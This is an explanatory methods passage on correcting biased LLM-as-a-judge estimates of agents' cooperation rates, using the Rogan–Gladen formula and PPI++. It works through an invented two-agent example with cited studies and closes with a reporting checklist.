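Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, provided that $s + c$ is not 1. If the sum is 1, the judge credits uncooperative episodes as often as cooperative ones, so its verdicts contain no information about cooperation.

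In the invented example of agents A and B, the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 for both, but its specificity was 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B. The corrected rates are

$$p_A = \frac{0.61 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.60 \qquad p_B = \frac{0.675 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = 0.50$$

These are the true rates, and A is back in front.

Now suppose the team pools its labels and uses one specificity for both agents. With equal numbers of uncooperative episodes from each agent, the pooled specificity would be 0.75. The corrected rates become 0.51 for A and 0.61 for B, so the less cooperative agent still leads, and its lead grows from 6.5 points to about 9. A shared correction cannot reverse the agents' order, because it subtracts the same number from both reported rates and divides both by the same positive number. The team therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each agent.

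*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this failure in real data from another field. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard test, and Mistral Large judged their answers. One model's true lead over the other is calculated from the official answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
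| Official answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval excluded the true value. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty, but their interval is too wide to be useful because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma, $s + c - 1$ was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

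PPI++ starts from the human labels instead. It takes the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{q}_{\text{other}} - \hat{q}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the rate from the human labels, and the two $\hat{q}$ terms are the judge's rates for the other episodes and for the labelled ones. Suppose people find that B cooperated in 54% of 100 labelled episodes, while the judge's rate is 70% for the same episodes and 67.5% for another 200. The labelled sample seems to be slightly more cooperative than the rest. The best weight $\lambda$ is about 0.42, so the estimate falls to 53%. With a poor judge, $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0 and the estimate approaches $\bar{Y}$. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ gave the right leader but made its lead three times too large.

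### How many labels are enough?

Suppose people label 100 random episodes of each agent, and the judge alone scores another 200 of each. If A's true lead over B is 10 points, this table gives the standard error of the estimated lead, calculated from the usual variance formulas.

| Method | Standard error of the lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.0 |
| A separate correction for each agent | 10.4 |
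| PPI++ | 5.6 |

The standard error would have to be about 5 points to distinguish the lead from zero, and none of the methods gets it quite that low. The correction also does worse than ignoring the judge. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of episodes, its standard error would be 7.5 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

Lee and colleagues derive when the correction is worth using. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on cooperative and uncooperative episodes, the judge must be at least 85% accurate, even with unlimited episodes. They tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbots and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

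They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points. The corrected rate is zero, and the interval is cut off there because a rate cannot be negative. Most cooperation rates would need more labels for the same precision.

PPI++ looks like the better choice here, but it needs a representative sample of labelled episodes. Lee and colleagues show that its basic version becomes biased if the share of successes differs between the labelled episodes and the rest. The correction formula stays valid despite this difference, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. A team that reuses labels from an earlier run, in which the agents cooperated more often, should therefore be wary of PPI++.

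Very small samples can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. An agent that nearly always cooperates would cause the same problem, because a random sample would contain very few uncooperative episodes.

Uncertainty estimates must also account for how the data are grouped. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to pairs of comments on scientific papers. Pairs about the same paper are not independent, so the researchers built their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, along with the judge's error rates. A simulation team should likewise resample whole episodes, since all five workers heard the same speech. The researchers also acknowledge that they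 assumed, without testing it, that the judge's error rates would hold for pairs in which people wrote both comments. They had measured those rates without any such pairs. Applying A's error rates to B would carry the same kind of risk.

The people who label the sample should not see the judge's verdict or know which agent they are reading. In the recommender study, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The team also needs transcripts that were not used to write the judge's prompt. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched 80% of the reference scores on 15 collections of code, but the same prompt matched only 52% on all 54.

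### What a published result should state

A simulation can use one model to narrate, another to extract promises and a third to rate conduct, so researchers have to report what each one did. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) starts with a similar distinction between models that evaluate another model's output and models that annotate other text.

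For the strike, a report on agents A and B might contain these entries, all of them invented:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Exact model name and release date, temperature 0, all runs in June |
| Rubric | Full prompt in the appendix, unchanged since March |
| What the judge saw | The evening's conversation and the narrated morning, without stored choices or pay |
| Repeat scores | 50 transcripts scored five times, with at least one changed verdict in 4 of them |
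| Human agreement | 100 episodes per agent, sensitivity 0.95 for both, specificity 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B |
| Ranking by stored choices | A 60%, B 50% |
| Ranking by the judge, uncorrected | B 67.5%, A 61% |

Knowing what the judge saw can change how a reader interprets the results. The 92.5% agreement in SocialGym would look like much stronger evidence if He and colleagues had not stated that their judge's transcripts included the game outcomes. They also disclose that they pooled all pairs of players, so episodes with more pairs count for more.

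If the team corrects the judge's rates, Fiedler recommends that it name the method, say whether it used the same correction for all agents, and state which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. When the judge's error rates are high or differ between agents, the team should weaken its claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

If the judge or the prompt changed during the study, the report should include the anchor transcripts. The team should also publish all the transcripts, or at least those on which the two methods disagree. In this example, the judge credited B with cooperation in 40 episodes where the stored choice was WORK. A reader who wants to know why B came first should start with those.
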